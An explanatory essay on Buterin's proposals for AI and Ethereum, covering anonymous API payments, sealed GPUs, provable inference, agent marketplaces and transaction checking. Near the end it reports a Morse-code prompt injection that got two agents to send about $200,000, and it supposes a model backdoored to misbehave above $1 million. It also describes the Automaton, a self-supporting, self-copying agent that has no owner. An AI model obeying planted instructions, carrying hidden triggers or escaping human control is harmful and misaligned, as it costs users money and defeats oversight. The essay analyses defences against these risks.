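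3. With each request she sends a zero-knowledge proof that one of the hashes on the list is hers, without showing which, and that she has enough money.
4. The server checks the proof, makes sure the ticket is new and answers. If the answer cost one cent, the server signs a refund for $4.99.
5. Ana stores the refund and counts it in her later proofs.

She has enough money for ticket *i* if (*i* + 1) × *C* ≤ *D* + *R*, where *C* is the maximum cost of a request, *D* her deposit and *R* her refunds so far. Without refunds, she could make only 20 requests. If each request costs a cent and she waits for each refund before sending the next, she can make 9,501, after which her balance is below $5. These prices are realistic, as one user in the discussion under *ZK API Usage Credits* reported needing a budget of over $5 to send requests that cost about a cent on average.

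The server doesn't know who Ana is, so it needs some way to stop her from using the same ticket for two requests. Every request therefore also reveals one point on a secret line:

*y* = *k* + *a* × *x*

Here *x* is a hash of her message, and *a*, the slope of the line, is a hash of her key and the ticket number. Suppose *k* is 7, the slope for ticket 0 is 3 and her message hashes to 2. Then *y* = 7 + 3 × 2 = 13, and the server has the point (2, 13). Many lines pass through that point, so the key could be 7 with a slope of 3, 3 with a slope of 5, or 1 with a slope of 6.

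If Ana uses ticket 0 again for a message that hashes to 5, she also reveals (5, 22). The server can then calculate the slope, (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, and her key, 13 − 3 × 2 = 7, which catches her. Each ticket also carries a label, called a nullifier, made by hashing the slope. The server compares the two requests because they have the same label.

If she had used ticket 1 instead, the slope would have been different, say 4, and the second point would have been (5, 27). The line through (2, 13) and (5, 27) gives the wrong key, 11/3. Sending the same request twice is also harmless, because it produces the same point. The real system uses enormous numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, so nobody can find the key by trying every possibility.

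Anyone who recovers Ana's key can take her deposit and recompute the labels of all her tickets. With the key, the server could pick out every request she has ever made, whether it recovered the key itself or got it from a thief who copied it from her laptop.

People in the discussion pointed out that Ana could exploit the payment system by cheating on purpose. If the provider collects its money after every ten requests, she could make nine, reuse a ticket, and race to claim her own deposit before the provider does. One person suggested freezing a cheat's deposit for a while so that the provider could claim its share. Another doubted that a good method for limiting how often people use a service was also a good way to pay for it.

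### What the payment doesn't hide

Critics raised the more basic objection that people reveal their identities in what they write. A prompt may contain an employer's name or a home address, and software is getting better at recognising authors by their style. Each request in a conversation also normally includes the earlier messages, so the server can link those requests regardless of how the user pays.

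In Crapis and Buterin's thread, Omarespejel, a former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, listed other clues that could link requests to one person. The server can measure how long each answer is and how quickly its first word arrives, and over many requests it could group these measurements by person. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models, timing differences revealed almost perfectly whether two requests began with the same eight tokens. The developers have since fixed this flaw.

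He proposed selling answers in a few fixed sizes, so that all requests of one size would look alike and nobody would need refunds. He estimated the extra cost at 20 to 40 per cent. The user with the $5 budget thought it would be closer to a hundredfold, because nobody knows beforehand whether a hard question will take 100 tokens of reasoning or 100,000.

The same user defended the design as one layer among several. A mixnet, a chain of relays that shuffles many people's messages, would hide Ana's internet address, and a small local model would remove personal details before a prompt left her machine. Even if the server linked 80 per cent of her requests, the other 20 per cent would stay anonymous. This improves on an ordinary account, where one identifying prompt exposes everything. But the requests she most wants to hide may well be among the 80 per cent, since someone who asks about an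 illness for months will probably send many similar ones.

A user's deposit can also reveal who she is. It is a public transaction, often from an address that a currency exchange can match to a passport. If she deposits money and a new customer starts sending requests a few minutes later, an observer can guess that she is the customer. She would do better to wait before sending requests, or to pay from a system that hides where the money came from.

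Most of the design doesn't need a blockchain. The Open Anonymity Project uses blind signatures instead. A blind signature works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The seller signs a token without seeing it, and later recognises its own signature but can't tell which customer it signed for. The project's *oa-chat* uses this method to give the user a fresh access key for every session. The project's founders, doctoral students at Stanford and Michigan, explained their work on Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*. LLM-Tor sells blind-signed credits that customers redeem through Tor, a network that hides internet addresses.

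Both are working software, while developers at Zeko, a blockchain project, have built a demonstration of most of Crapis and Buterin's design, leaving out the anonymous punishment of cheats. Ethereum's advantage is that a contract holds the deposit, so a seller can't disappear with everyone's credits. This protection may not be worth the trouble for a customer who buys $10 of credit at a time.

### Computing on hidden data

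A provider can protect the prompt itself by running the model in a trusted execution environment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) covers a setup in which an Intel processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and an Nvidia GPU extends the protection to the model, the prompts and the replies. Data traveling between the chips is also encrypted. The GPU releases its keys only after the attestation, the signed evidence of which program is running, passes verification.

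Sealed GPUs are on the market. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), Stanford's Hazy Research reported finding no ready-made code that protected a chat all the way from a laptop to a sealed GPU, so its researchers wrote their own. Merbaum and colleagues describe sealed chips as fast enough for practical use but warn that the chips' security sometimes fails.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, cites three recent attacks through the computer's memory. TEE.fail uses an interposer, which is hardware fitted between the processor and its memory. BadRAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, so an attacker can reach protected data through an unprotected address. Battering RAM combines the two ideas at low cost. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites other attacks, including Heracles against AMD's system and TDXploit against Intel's.

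An attacker needs access to the machine to fit an interposer. That rules out a remote hacker but not the staff of the company that runs the machine, from whom the user is trying to keep the prompt. *C8s* (2026) explains that a secure GPU does not make up for a broken processor, because the processor anchors the attestation for both. Buterin accepts that sealed chips "get broken all the time" but still recommends them, provided the user's own device checks the attestation. That seems right for someone who mainly wants to avoid routine logging, but a dissident whose government can put pressure on the data centre should be more careful.

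Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip, because the server calculates with encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can read. For now, it requires far too much computation to be practical. Merbaum and colleagues estimate that it can take orders of magnitude more than the original computation, and Buterin notes that anyone who could afford to run a model this way remotely could also afford to run it at home.

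Multi-party computation divides the work between computers so that no single one sees the data. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a method that uses two servers, neither of which learns anything about the prompt unless they collude. The method is 11 to 14 times faster than the best earlier one and gives the servers no extra work. A user could run a 70-billion-parameter model with 179 MB of storage instead of 140 GB. The method still requires two companies that will both run the model and never share their data with each other, even under a court order.

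Merbaum and colleagues' method needs only one server and hides the user's numbers by adding secret numbers to them. Suppose the server multiplies by 3 and the user wants to hide the number 5. She adds a secret 4 and sends 9. The server returns 27, and she subtracts 3 × 4 = 12 to get 15. This saves her no work with a single number, because she has to multiply the 4 herself, but the researchers choose their secret numbers so that removing them takes much less work than the original calculation.

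However, she has to do this for every large multiplication in the model, with a trip across the network each time. If a token took 200 trips over a connection with a 10-millisecond delay, she would wait two seconds for it. The researchers tested this private mode on neighbouring GPUs in a data centre, where the delay is tiny.

### Proving which model answered

A user also can't tell whether the answer came from the model she paid for. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. The provider can address this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights and proving that each answer came from those weights.

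Such proofs take a lot of computation because running a model involves an enormous number of calculations, and the server must do extra cryptographic work to prove them all. The calculations must also come out exactly the same each time. Models normally use rounded decimals, and the results can change slightly with the software or with how many requests the GPU handles at once. One different token then changes everything after it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which lowers quality somewhat. On a standard text, this version and the original model had the same first choice of token 86.3 per cent of the time.

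| System | Model | Measured speed | Time to check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 s | Gailly and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | 19 s | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | one new token after a 1,024-token prompt in 58.8 s | about 21 s | Merbaum and colleagues |
| Maverick, checking only | Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | 7 to 33 tokens a second | included | Merbaum and colleagues |

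The figure for DeepProve, the smallest of these efforts by model size, comes from *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026). They raised the system's top speed to 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines. The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the hardware differs and so does what each system proves. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops. FlashProve, which Anthropic released as open source in November, normally checks a single token. It is faster in bulk, and by Solberg's figures gets through 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens in under four minutes, or about nine seconds each.

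Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as simply running the model. FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as long, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The start-up Attestable also announced proofs for language models in August, but its results were early and came from a single GPU, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

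Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Few people would pay that for every message, but they could check a random sample instead. If a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for one answer in ten, a user who demands proof of 50 answers chosen at random has a 99.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of catching it, for $3.20. This works only if she chooses the answers after they arrive and the provider has agreed to prove any she picks.

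Maverick is so much faster because the server sends the results of its multiplications without a proof, and the user's computer checks them. Suppose the server has to multiply a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the numbers (5, 6). The right answers are 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39. The user's computer picks two random weights, say 2 and 1, and combines the rows into 2 × (1, 2) + 1 × (3, 4) = (5, 8). Multiplying this row by (5, 6) gives 5 × 5 + 8 × 6 = 73, which matches the server's answers combined with the same weights, 2 × 17 + 1 × 39. If the server had returned 40 instead of 39, its answers would have combined to 74, and the check would have caught the error.

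In a real model, one combined row replaces thousands. Combining them all would take as long as the multiplication, so Merbaum and colleagues encode the table beforehand, and a few rows of the encoded table are then enough. With this method, a laptop that couldn't run the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 at all produced 7 to 15 checked tokens a second. The weights must be public, so a company with a secret model would need something like FlashProve, which hides them. Sable doesn't hide them, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

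None of the four systems in the table, when used this way, hides the prompt from the server. A proof shows that the server ran the right model, but it can't show that nobody kept a copy of the prompt. Of the tools that work at ordinary speed today, only the sealed chip offers evidence about whether prompts are logged.

### Anonymity and misuse

A provider that can't link a customer's requests can't notice when the customer splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. It can still refuse an obviously dangerous request, even if the model runs inside a sealed chip, because the filter could run there too. But it can't review the customer's history or ban them permanently.

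Crapis and Buterin propose a second deposit, which the provider can have destroyed if a request breaks its rules, for example by asking how to build a weapon. The provider can't keep the money, so it gains nothing by accusing innocent people, and the public record shows how often it has deposits destroyed. But the provider identifies the offending request by its ticket label, which is designed not to reveal the depositor, and the proposal doesn't explain how the contract finds the right deposit. Customers might have to prove with each new request that none of their old tickets is on a public list of offences.

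False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose the provider's filter flags one in 10,000 innocent requests. Over her 9,501 requests, Ana has a 61 per cent chance of losing her second deposit at least once. A provider would normally wait for a second or third offence before punishing anyone, but here it can't tell whether two offences came from the same person. Ana also can't easily appeal without giving up her anonymity. If the deposit is small enough for her to risk, a well-funded criminal can afford to lose it many times.

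The harm from anonymous access depends on the model. Anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can already download it or rent a GPU to run it on, without a provider watching, so selling them anonymous access adds little. Anonymous access to the most capable closed models is riskier, because providers would give up monitoring during the months when defenders have those models' abilities and most attackers don't. Companies could offer anonymous access to older models first. Someone who only wants to ask about an illness would lose very little by using an older model.

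## Ethereum as a marketplace for AI agents

An agent that can pay for a model's answer can also pay another agent to do a whole job. Buterin's second February proposal was for Ethereum to handle these deals, including payments, deposits and eventually disputes.

Buterin pointed out that a company can give orders to its own agents. Agents from two small firms need another way to cooperate, because either might take the money without doing the work, or take the work without paying. If only agents with the same owner can cooperate, the companies with the most agents will have an advantage that smaller owners can't match by joining forces. According to ForkLog, Buterin wanted to give AIs a way to deal with each other so that decentralised AI systems would become viable.

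Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) already let one agent describe its skills to another and hand over a task. But De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) complained in *ERC-8004* that A2A stayed within organisations and assumed that the agents trusted each other. Their draft was the first version of the Ethereum standard that Buterin very probably named in February.

Another reason to use a blockchain, according to *The Agent Economy* (2026), is that nobody can sue an agent, so a smart contract has to both decide disputes and enforce the decisions. This is a little overstated, since people can usually sue the agent's owner. But hardly anyone would sue over $5 or be able to sue an anonymous owner.

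### One job, from search to dispute

Suppose a bookshop's agent wants a Japanese catalogue translated into English and will pay $100.

The Identity Registry is the first of three public lists in Ethereum's ERC-8004. Each registered agent has a number and a link to a file that gives its name, what it does, how to reach it and which kinds of checking it accepts. The registry shows that the file belongs to that agent, but according to *ERC-8004*, it can't guarantee that the agent can do what the file advertises or that the agent is harmless. An identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so a swindler could buy one with a good record.

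The bookshop's agent then looks up the translator in the Reputation Registry, where past customers leave scores. An earlier draft let people review an agent only with that agent's permission. In the live version, anyone can leave a review except the agent's owner and operators. The old rule didn't prevent fake reviews either, because a dishonest agent could give permission to its own fake customers.

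The bookshop's agent buys a sample page for five cents before committing $100. It pays with x402, a payment protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase released in May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had gone almost unused for decades.

1. The bookshop's agent asks the translator's server for the page.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and an address to pay.
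3. The agent signs a permission to transfer five cents, usually in USDC.
4. A go-between called a facilitator checks the signature, sends the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server sends the page.

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) points out that the customer cannot verify that the facilitator is doing its job correctly. None of these steps checks the translation either. The bookshop can risk five cents this way, but it needs more protection for $100.

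*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, proposes an escrow, in which a contract holds the money until the job is done. The bookshop's agent pays in $100 and the translator submits its work. A third party, the evaluator, then either marks the job as completed, which releases the money, or rejects the work. Only the evaluator can mark a submitted job as completed. If the job expires before the evaluator decides, the bookshop gets its money back, so a slow evaluator could cost an honest translator its fee. Someone in the *ERC-8183* discussion asked why the customer couldn't release the money itself, which would be faster in the ordinary case where nobody is unhappy.

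The evaluator could use ERC-8004's third list, the Validation Registry, which records independent checks of an agent's work. The translator posts a request with a link to the work, and a validator answers with a score from 0 to 100. The validator might run the job again, check a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation from a sealed chip, or be someone both sides trust. A proof or attestation can show which model produced the translation, but not whether the translation is good.

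The last part is arbitration. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a scheme in which the translator puts down a deposit before starting. The job counts as done unless the bookshop objects within a fixed period and puts down a matching deposit. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses money. Marginal Revolution's *Vitalik on AI and crypto* (2024) quoted Buterin proposing something similar, with AIs handling the early rounds and humans only the few cases that kept escalating.

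Disputes over pure computation are easier to settle than disputes over a translation, which has no single step that a blockchain can check. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion described AgentChain, a system in which two parties who disagree about a long calculation divide it into eight parts and find the first part where their results differ. They then divide that part into eight, and repeat the process until they reach a single step, which the blockchain can check directly. A calculation of four billion steps takes 11 rounds.

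### How large a deposit?

Buterin (2015), in *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets*, was already interested in deposits when Ethereum was a few months old. The basic calculation is simple. Suppose the translator can send a worthless text that cost it almost nothing to produce. It gains *g* if nobody notices. If somebody does notice, which happens with probability *p*, it gets no fee and loses its deposit *D*. Cheating doesn't pay when

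*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *g*

The bookshop's agent checks that the English is fluent but doesn't compare it with the Japanese, so suppose it catches a bad translation one time in five. With *g* = $100 and *p* = 0.2, 0.2 × *D* must be more than $80, so the deposit must be more than $400.

Judges also make mistakes, so the last column below shows how much deposits of this size would cost an honest worker per job, on average, if judges wrongly condemned 1 per cent of honest jobs.

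| Chance of catching a cheat | Deposit needed to deter a $100 fraud | Average loss to an honest worker |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $11 | $0.11 |
| 50% | $100 | $1 |
| 20% | $400 | $4 |
| 5% | $1,900 | $19 |
| 1% | $9,900 | $99 |

At the bottom of the table, an honest worker would lose about as much to wrong verdicts as it earned. So deposits work badly for tasks that are hard to check, and it is usually better to raise *p* than *D*. For example, the bookshop could slip in a few pages that it already has in English. If that raised the chance of catching a cheat to one in two, the deposit would fall from $400 to $100.

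Checking a small job can cost more than the job itself. A five-cent job with *p* = 0.2 needs a deposit of only 20 cents, but an evaluator might charge ten cents. The bookshop's agent could instead check one job in 20 and require a deposit of 95 cents. The translator would probably want to use one deposit for thousands of jobs, but then it could cheat on 1,000 of them at once. It would almost certainly get caught, but it would lose only 95 cents and keep about $47.50 from the jobs that nobody checked. A shared deposit therefore has to grow with the number of jobs open at once.

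Some experimental evidence supports deposits. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated markets in which AI agents sold goods of varying quality. When sellers had only their reputations to lose, high-quality goods became rarer in the late rounds, when there was little future business to protect. When sellers backed their claims with money in escrow, quality held up. By the paper's calculation, a seller of good products could earn 16 a round this way, compared with 9 in a market full of bad ones. But most of this advantage disappears if the escrow money comes out of the production budget, as it would for a small business without savings.

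### Who checks the checker?

Deposits and escrow both need an evaluator to decide whether the work was good, and a dishonest worker can target the evaluator instead. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agent commerce, lists four ways to do this: bribing the evaluator, flooding the pool of candidates with fake evaluators, secretly being the evaluator, or getting in ahead of the appointment to insert a dishonest one.

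One remedy is to take a deposit from the evaluator as well. A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread noted that this works only if the evaluator would lose more than it could gain from corruption. Someone must also decide whether the evaluator was corrupt, and that person may need watching too.

Another option is to use several evaluators. *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* (林, 2026) describes a draft standard from June that lets a customer specify how many validators to use and how many independent operators they must come from. If three independent evaluators each had a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the majority would be corrupt about 3 per cent of the time. But three operators might well run the same language model, and the same trick could then work on all three copies.

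A contract can also do without an evaluator if its terms are precise enough. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, from October 2026, gives the example of an agent booking a trip. The client writes the conditions in a formal language, and before each action the agent must supply a machine-checked proof that they are met. If a planted instruction leads the agent to try to send a passport to a stranger, the action fails because the stranger is not an approved recipient. Once the agent has proved that the trip is arranged, the escrow pays out automatically. The agent can prove that a hotel has a recorded rating of five, but not that the hotel is nice, which is a matter of opinion.

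### Registrations and reviews

ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, but only in part. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working Validation Registry on the main networks by mid-May, and Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* documentation lists only the other two registries. The more valuable jobs were meant to rely on the Validation Registry, the official list for independent checks.

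Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on three networks up to 13 May. Base is a cheaper network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. BNB Smart Chain, a competitor that runs the same kind of programs, had just over half of the 173,473 registrations.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
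| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of lifting an agent's score above 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from the same source. This may catch some innocent people, because a company that manages many customers' wallets also funds them from one place. But other evidence suggests that most reviews are worthless. On each network, at most 1.3 per cent of reviews came with evidence of a payment or a task. The reviews on BNB Smart Chain came from just 76 reviewers, who wrote an average of 387 each. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) displays an early review on Ethereum that gives an agent 80 points and praises how "they've standardized agent interactions",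 but doesn't mention any job.

Faking a score is cheap because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average. An agent with ten reviews averaging 80 could reach 90 by adding ten fake perfect scores, for under three cents on Base. The live version also accepts scores above 100 and below zero, so an attacker can ruin an honest competitor's average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring proof that the reviewer was a customer.

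Registrations have kept growing. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts them at over 550,000 by October, while the commercial tracker ASPERN counted 941,317, perhaps because it covers more networks. ASPERN could read a description for only 22 per cent of the registrations it counted. It also found 412,718 jobs between agents on Base and $1.0 million in total payments between agents, so those jobs paid at most about $2.40 each on average.

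OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that about 95 per cent of agents on Ethereum's main network were inactive in early June, and that agents rarely reviewed each other. Readers replied that agents may still be cooperating, since most of their work isn't recorded on a blockchain. That is possible, but if so, they seem to be cooperating without the registry.

### Payments that go in circles

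The payment figures look much better at first. x402 handled over 160 million payments in the year to June 2026. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines 136.7 million of them, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. These were worth $44.1 million in total, or 32 cents each on average.

Ling and colleagues asked whether the money reached anyone other than the payer. In 21 per cent of payments it provably did not, because the wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other. Another 64 per cent of payments went between wallets with linked funding. In the largest such group, the operator gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to the operator's collection point, which sent 98 per cent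 of the money back to where it started. Some of these internal payments could be a company's bookkeeping for real customers, so the researchers don't call them fake.

That leaves the amount of genuine trade very uncertain. At most $20.3 million wasn't provably circular, but only $188,000 demonstrably reached a service listed in the protocol's main catalogue. The catalogue's 25,163 entries for Base belonged to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10.

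The facilitators pay the network fees, so a seller can pay itself at almost no cost. They paid about $356,000 in fees for all 136.7 million payments, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. This weakens one remedy that Xiong and colleagues suggest, which is for the registry to accept reviews only from paying customers. A dishonest seller could still pay itself from another wallet and then review itself.

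Zhang and colleagues offer a stronger defence. In their system, each agent states how much money it will risk on each agent it trusts, and a payment to a stranger must follow a chain of these promises. Suppose two honest agents each trust a swindler with $10. Even if the swindler creates 10,000 fake identities that vouch for each other with enormous sums, honest agents can't have more than $20 at risk with the whole group. After a bad job, the customer's complaint permanently lowers that limit.

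The cost is 4 to 21 cents a payment, which is reasonable for a $100 translation but too high for a five-cent page. The chains also have to start with a set of agents that everybody assumes to be honest, and newcomers pay one of these agents to get in. Whoever chooses that first set has a lot of power over the market.

### Cards and company wallets

Card networks and technology companies are building their own ways for agents to pay. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) names the Trusted Agent Protocol from Visa, the Agent Payments Protocol from Google, and the Machine Payments Protocol from the payment company Stripe and Tempo Labs. Some of these protocols can also use blockchains. Tempo Labs develops one, and according to *SoK*, Google's protocol supports escrow in smart contracts. But an agent that pays by card doesn't need a blockchain.

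x402 has carried by far the most payments of this group, but its lead in number means little after the findings of Ling and colleagues, and its payments are tiny. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I’m an Agent*, reports that purchases through Muse, Meta's personal agent, averaged over $200, and that 10 million Americans downloaded it in 40 days. If one in 100 of them bought a single thing, they spent about $20 million. That is roughly the most that genuine x402 trade on Base could have amounted to in nine months. The comparison is not quite fair, because Muse mainly shops for people and x402 mainly sells data and computing to programs. But it does show where the money is.

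TodayOnChain objects that the systems from Mastercard and Google prove that a customer authorised a purchase, but not that the customer got what was promised. This is true, but card customers can also ask their bank to reverse a payment, and the merchant then has to argue its case. Banks know who the merchant is, and often hold back some of its income in case of complaints. Cards have therefore had versions of the identity check, the deposit and the arbitration for decades.

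Card fees make very small payments impractical. A typical American online card fee is about 30 cents plus 2.9 per cent, which would take nearly all of an average x402 payment. The usual solution is a prepaid account, where the customer pays, say, $20 by card and spends it a fraction of a cent at a time. That works well with a supplier the customer uses every day. But an agent that wants one five-cent page from each of 200 unfamiliar sellers would need 200 accounts, so x402 is clearly better there. Ethereum also has an advantage when a seller can't get a card account because of its location or because it is too small or too new.

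### Does the marketplace spread power?

Buterin's argument is sound, though limited. If strangers' agents can make reliable deals, a group of small firms can do what previously took one large company. Anyone could also join a public registry without permission, and sellers could take their records with them, whereas a seller that Amazon removes loses its reviews.

But large companies can use the same market, and deposits give them an advantage. A firm with 50 open translation jobs at $400 each must lock up $20,000, which is easy for a technology giant but hard for a two-person firm. A well-known company might not need a deposit, because customers could find it and sue it. If fake reviews make the public scores useless, customers will go back to choosing well-known companies.

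The network is also quite centralised so far. One facilitator handled 64 per cent of the x402 payments on Base, and Ling and colleagues found that three operators accounted for more than half of all payments. The richest 1 per cent of wallets owned 58.5 per cent of the agents registered on Ethereum. Most payments are in USDC, whose issuer, Circle, can freeze the coins at any address. The payment graph looks like a collection of stars, each with an operator in the middle and its own wallets around it, rather than a market of agents trading with each other.

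This evidence is early, mostly from when x402 was about a year old and ERC-8004 only a few months old, and much of it describes people chasing rewards rather than trying to get work done. We therefore can't conclude from it that the idea would fail with real customers. But the marketplace mostly lacks ways to judge work, which more registrations or faster payments won't provide. In October, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* reported more draft standards, for group decisions and for finding agents' skills and tasks.

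The marketplace also doesn't change who makes the models. If the bookshop's agent and the translator's agent both run on the same company's model, that company can raise its prices for both or cut them off. Open-weight models would reduce this dependence more than any payment system would.

### Agents that work for themselves

A marketplace that requires no bank account or passport is open to agents with no human in charge. On 17 February, eight days after Buterin's post, the developer Sigil Wen announced such an agent, the Automaton, which was supposed to earn enough to support itself, improve itself and make copies of itself. Wen expected agents like it to far outnumber human users of the internet.

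On 19 February, Buterin objected that this lengthens the "feedback distance" and warned that once AI is powerful enough to be truly dangerous, such a project is "maximizing the risk of an irreversible anti-human outcome". He added that the point of Ethereum is to free people, not to create something that goes off on its own while people's lives stay the same or get worse. According to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*, he also mocked the idea that the Automaton was independent, since it ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

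Yet his own marketplace would supply most of what the Automaton needs. The Automaton could register an identity, since registration requires a wallet but not a person. It could sell services through x402, buy computing power with its earnings, and build a reputation under its own name. The standards provide no way to distinguish an agent that works for a bookshop from one that works for itself. Some developers want to go further. In the *ERC-8183* discussion, one asked for a job type in which a single agent would be the client, the worker and the evaluator, citing "agent sovereignty" as the motivation.

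For now, such an agent would probably go broke. Among the catalogue's recipients that had ever been paid, the median had earned $3.96 in total, too little to rent a powerful GPU for long. The dependence that Buterin mocked is also a safeguard, because OpenAI or Anthropic can close a misbehaving agent's account. An agent running an open-weight model on rented machines would be harder to stop, and it could pay the rent in USDC. Open models and payments that nobody can block, both of which Buterin favours, would together make it more practical to run the agents he fears.

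Ordinary use of the marketplace can also lengthen the feedback distance. If the bookshop's agent hires a translator, which hires a proofreader, which hires a typesetter, the bookseller sees only the finished catalogue. If each of the four agents does its part properly 95 per cent of the time, about one catalogue in five will contain an error, and it may be hard to tell which agent was at fault. Deposits don't solve this, because they punish cheating and not honest misunderstanding.

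Buterin could reply that people should keep control of their own agents, as he does at home, where his model needs his approval before it writes to anyone else. Owners could apply the same rule to money, letting an agent spend a few dollars on its own but not $100, and could stop its contractors from hiring others. They could set these limits in a smart contract, which would enforce them whatever the agent said. But nobody sets limits for an agent without an owner. Sellers of computing power could refuse customers that don't prove a person is responsible for them, and a zero-knowledge proof would let that person stay anonymous. Ethereum itself can't impose this rule on everyone, because anyone can use it without permission, including small firms and the Automaton.

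## AI that checks software and transactions

Buterin's third proposal in February was to have a local model read the program behind an Ethereum transaction before the user signs it. An owner who insists on approving every payment over $100 still has to know what she is approving. Her wallet shows a request to run part of a program, with inputs that look like a long string of letters and digits, and nobody can reverse the result once she signs. She would read the program first if she followed the rule "don't trust; verify", but almost nobody does, so people end up trusting the website that wrote the request.

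### A transaction without a website

In the Singapore talk that FintecDaily transcribed, Buterin said he had recently changed his record in the Ethereum Name Service, which links readable names to addresses and websites, by asking an AI agent on his own machine to write a script instead of using a conventional interface. The agent took about five minutes to write it. Buterin expects this approach to become normal.

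Doing without the website removes a point of attack. Buterin cited the attack on Safe, one of the largest crypto wallets, in which thieves stole about $1.4 billion. They tampered with the web page instead of breaking the smart contracts, so the people signing saw an ordinary transfer on their screens while they approved something else. Users download a web page again on every visit, so a page that was safe one day can be malicious the next.

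Suppose Ben wants to spend 300 USDC on ether, at the early December price of about $1,440. A careful version of Buterin's idea would work like this:

1. Ben tells his local model what he wants, in ordinary words.
2. The model finds an exchange's contract, reads its code and writes the transaction, which names the contract, the function to run and the inputs. One input is the least ether Ben will accept, say 0.205. If the price moves too far, the contract cancels the trade.
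3. A separate program runs the transaction on a private copy of Ethereum's current state and lists what changed. Ben has 300 USDC less and 0.208 ether more.
4. Ben compares the list with his wish and signs on a device that holds his key and has its own screen.

The simulator in step 3 runs code without interpreting any text, so persuasive wording can't change its result. That makes it a more useful check than a second copy of the same model. If the model writes a harmful transaction once in 1,000 jobs and an independent check misses one in 20 of those, a harmful transaction gets through once in 20,000 jobs. With a second copy as the check, the rate could climb back towards one in 1,000, because a trick that works on one copy will often work on the other.

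### How it can go wrong

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. Feedbagel's *Chainalysis Reports $36.7M in DeFi Losses from Unverified Smart Contracts* links to a report about an X user who got two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to send about $200,000 in tokens by writing the instructions in Morse code. An attacker could also hide instructions in a token's name or a comment in a contract's code. If the agent needed Ben's approval to send 300 USDC, he would probably notice that it was going to a stranger.

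The simulator has to list permissions as well as balances. An exchange usually needs permission before it can take a user's tokens, and many ask for unlimited permission so they don't have to ask again. Granting it doesn't change Ben's balance, but a thief who controls the contract can use it later to take his tokens. The owner of a hostile contract may also replace its code in the seconds between the simulation and the real transaction. To help protect against this, Ben can have the blockchain cancel the whole transaction if he receives less than his minimum of 0.205 ether.

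A model can also misread what Ben wants. If he types "send Sam 100", it may pick the wrong Sam, or send 100 ether ($144,000) instead of 100 dollars. The transaction is valid and the simulation is accurate, so only Ben can spot the mistake, and he may have stopped checking after approving fifty correct transactions in a row.

The model itself may be compromised. Its maker could have trained it to behave well except when a transaction exceeds $1 million, which ordinary use would never reveal. An independent simulator guards against that, but malicious software that controls Ben's whole computer can falsify the simulation too, so the signing device needs its own screen. Buterin has updated the old crypto saying "not your keys, not your coins" to "Not your silicon, not your keys".

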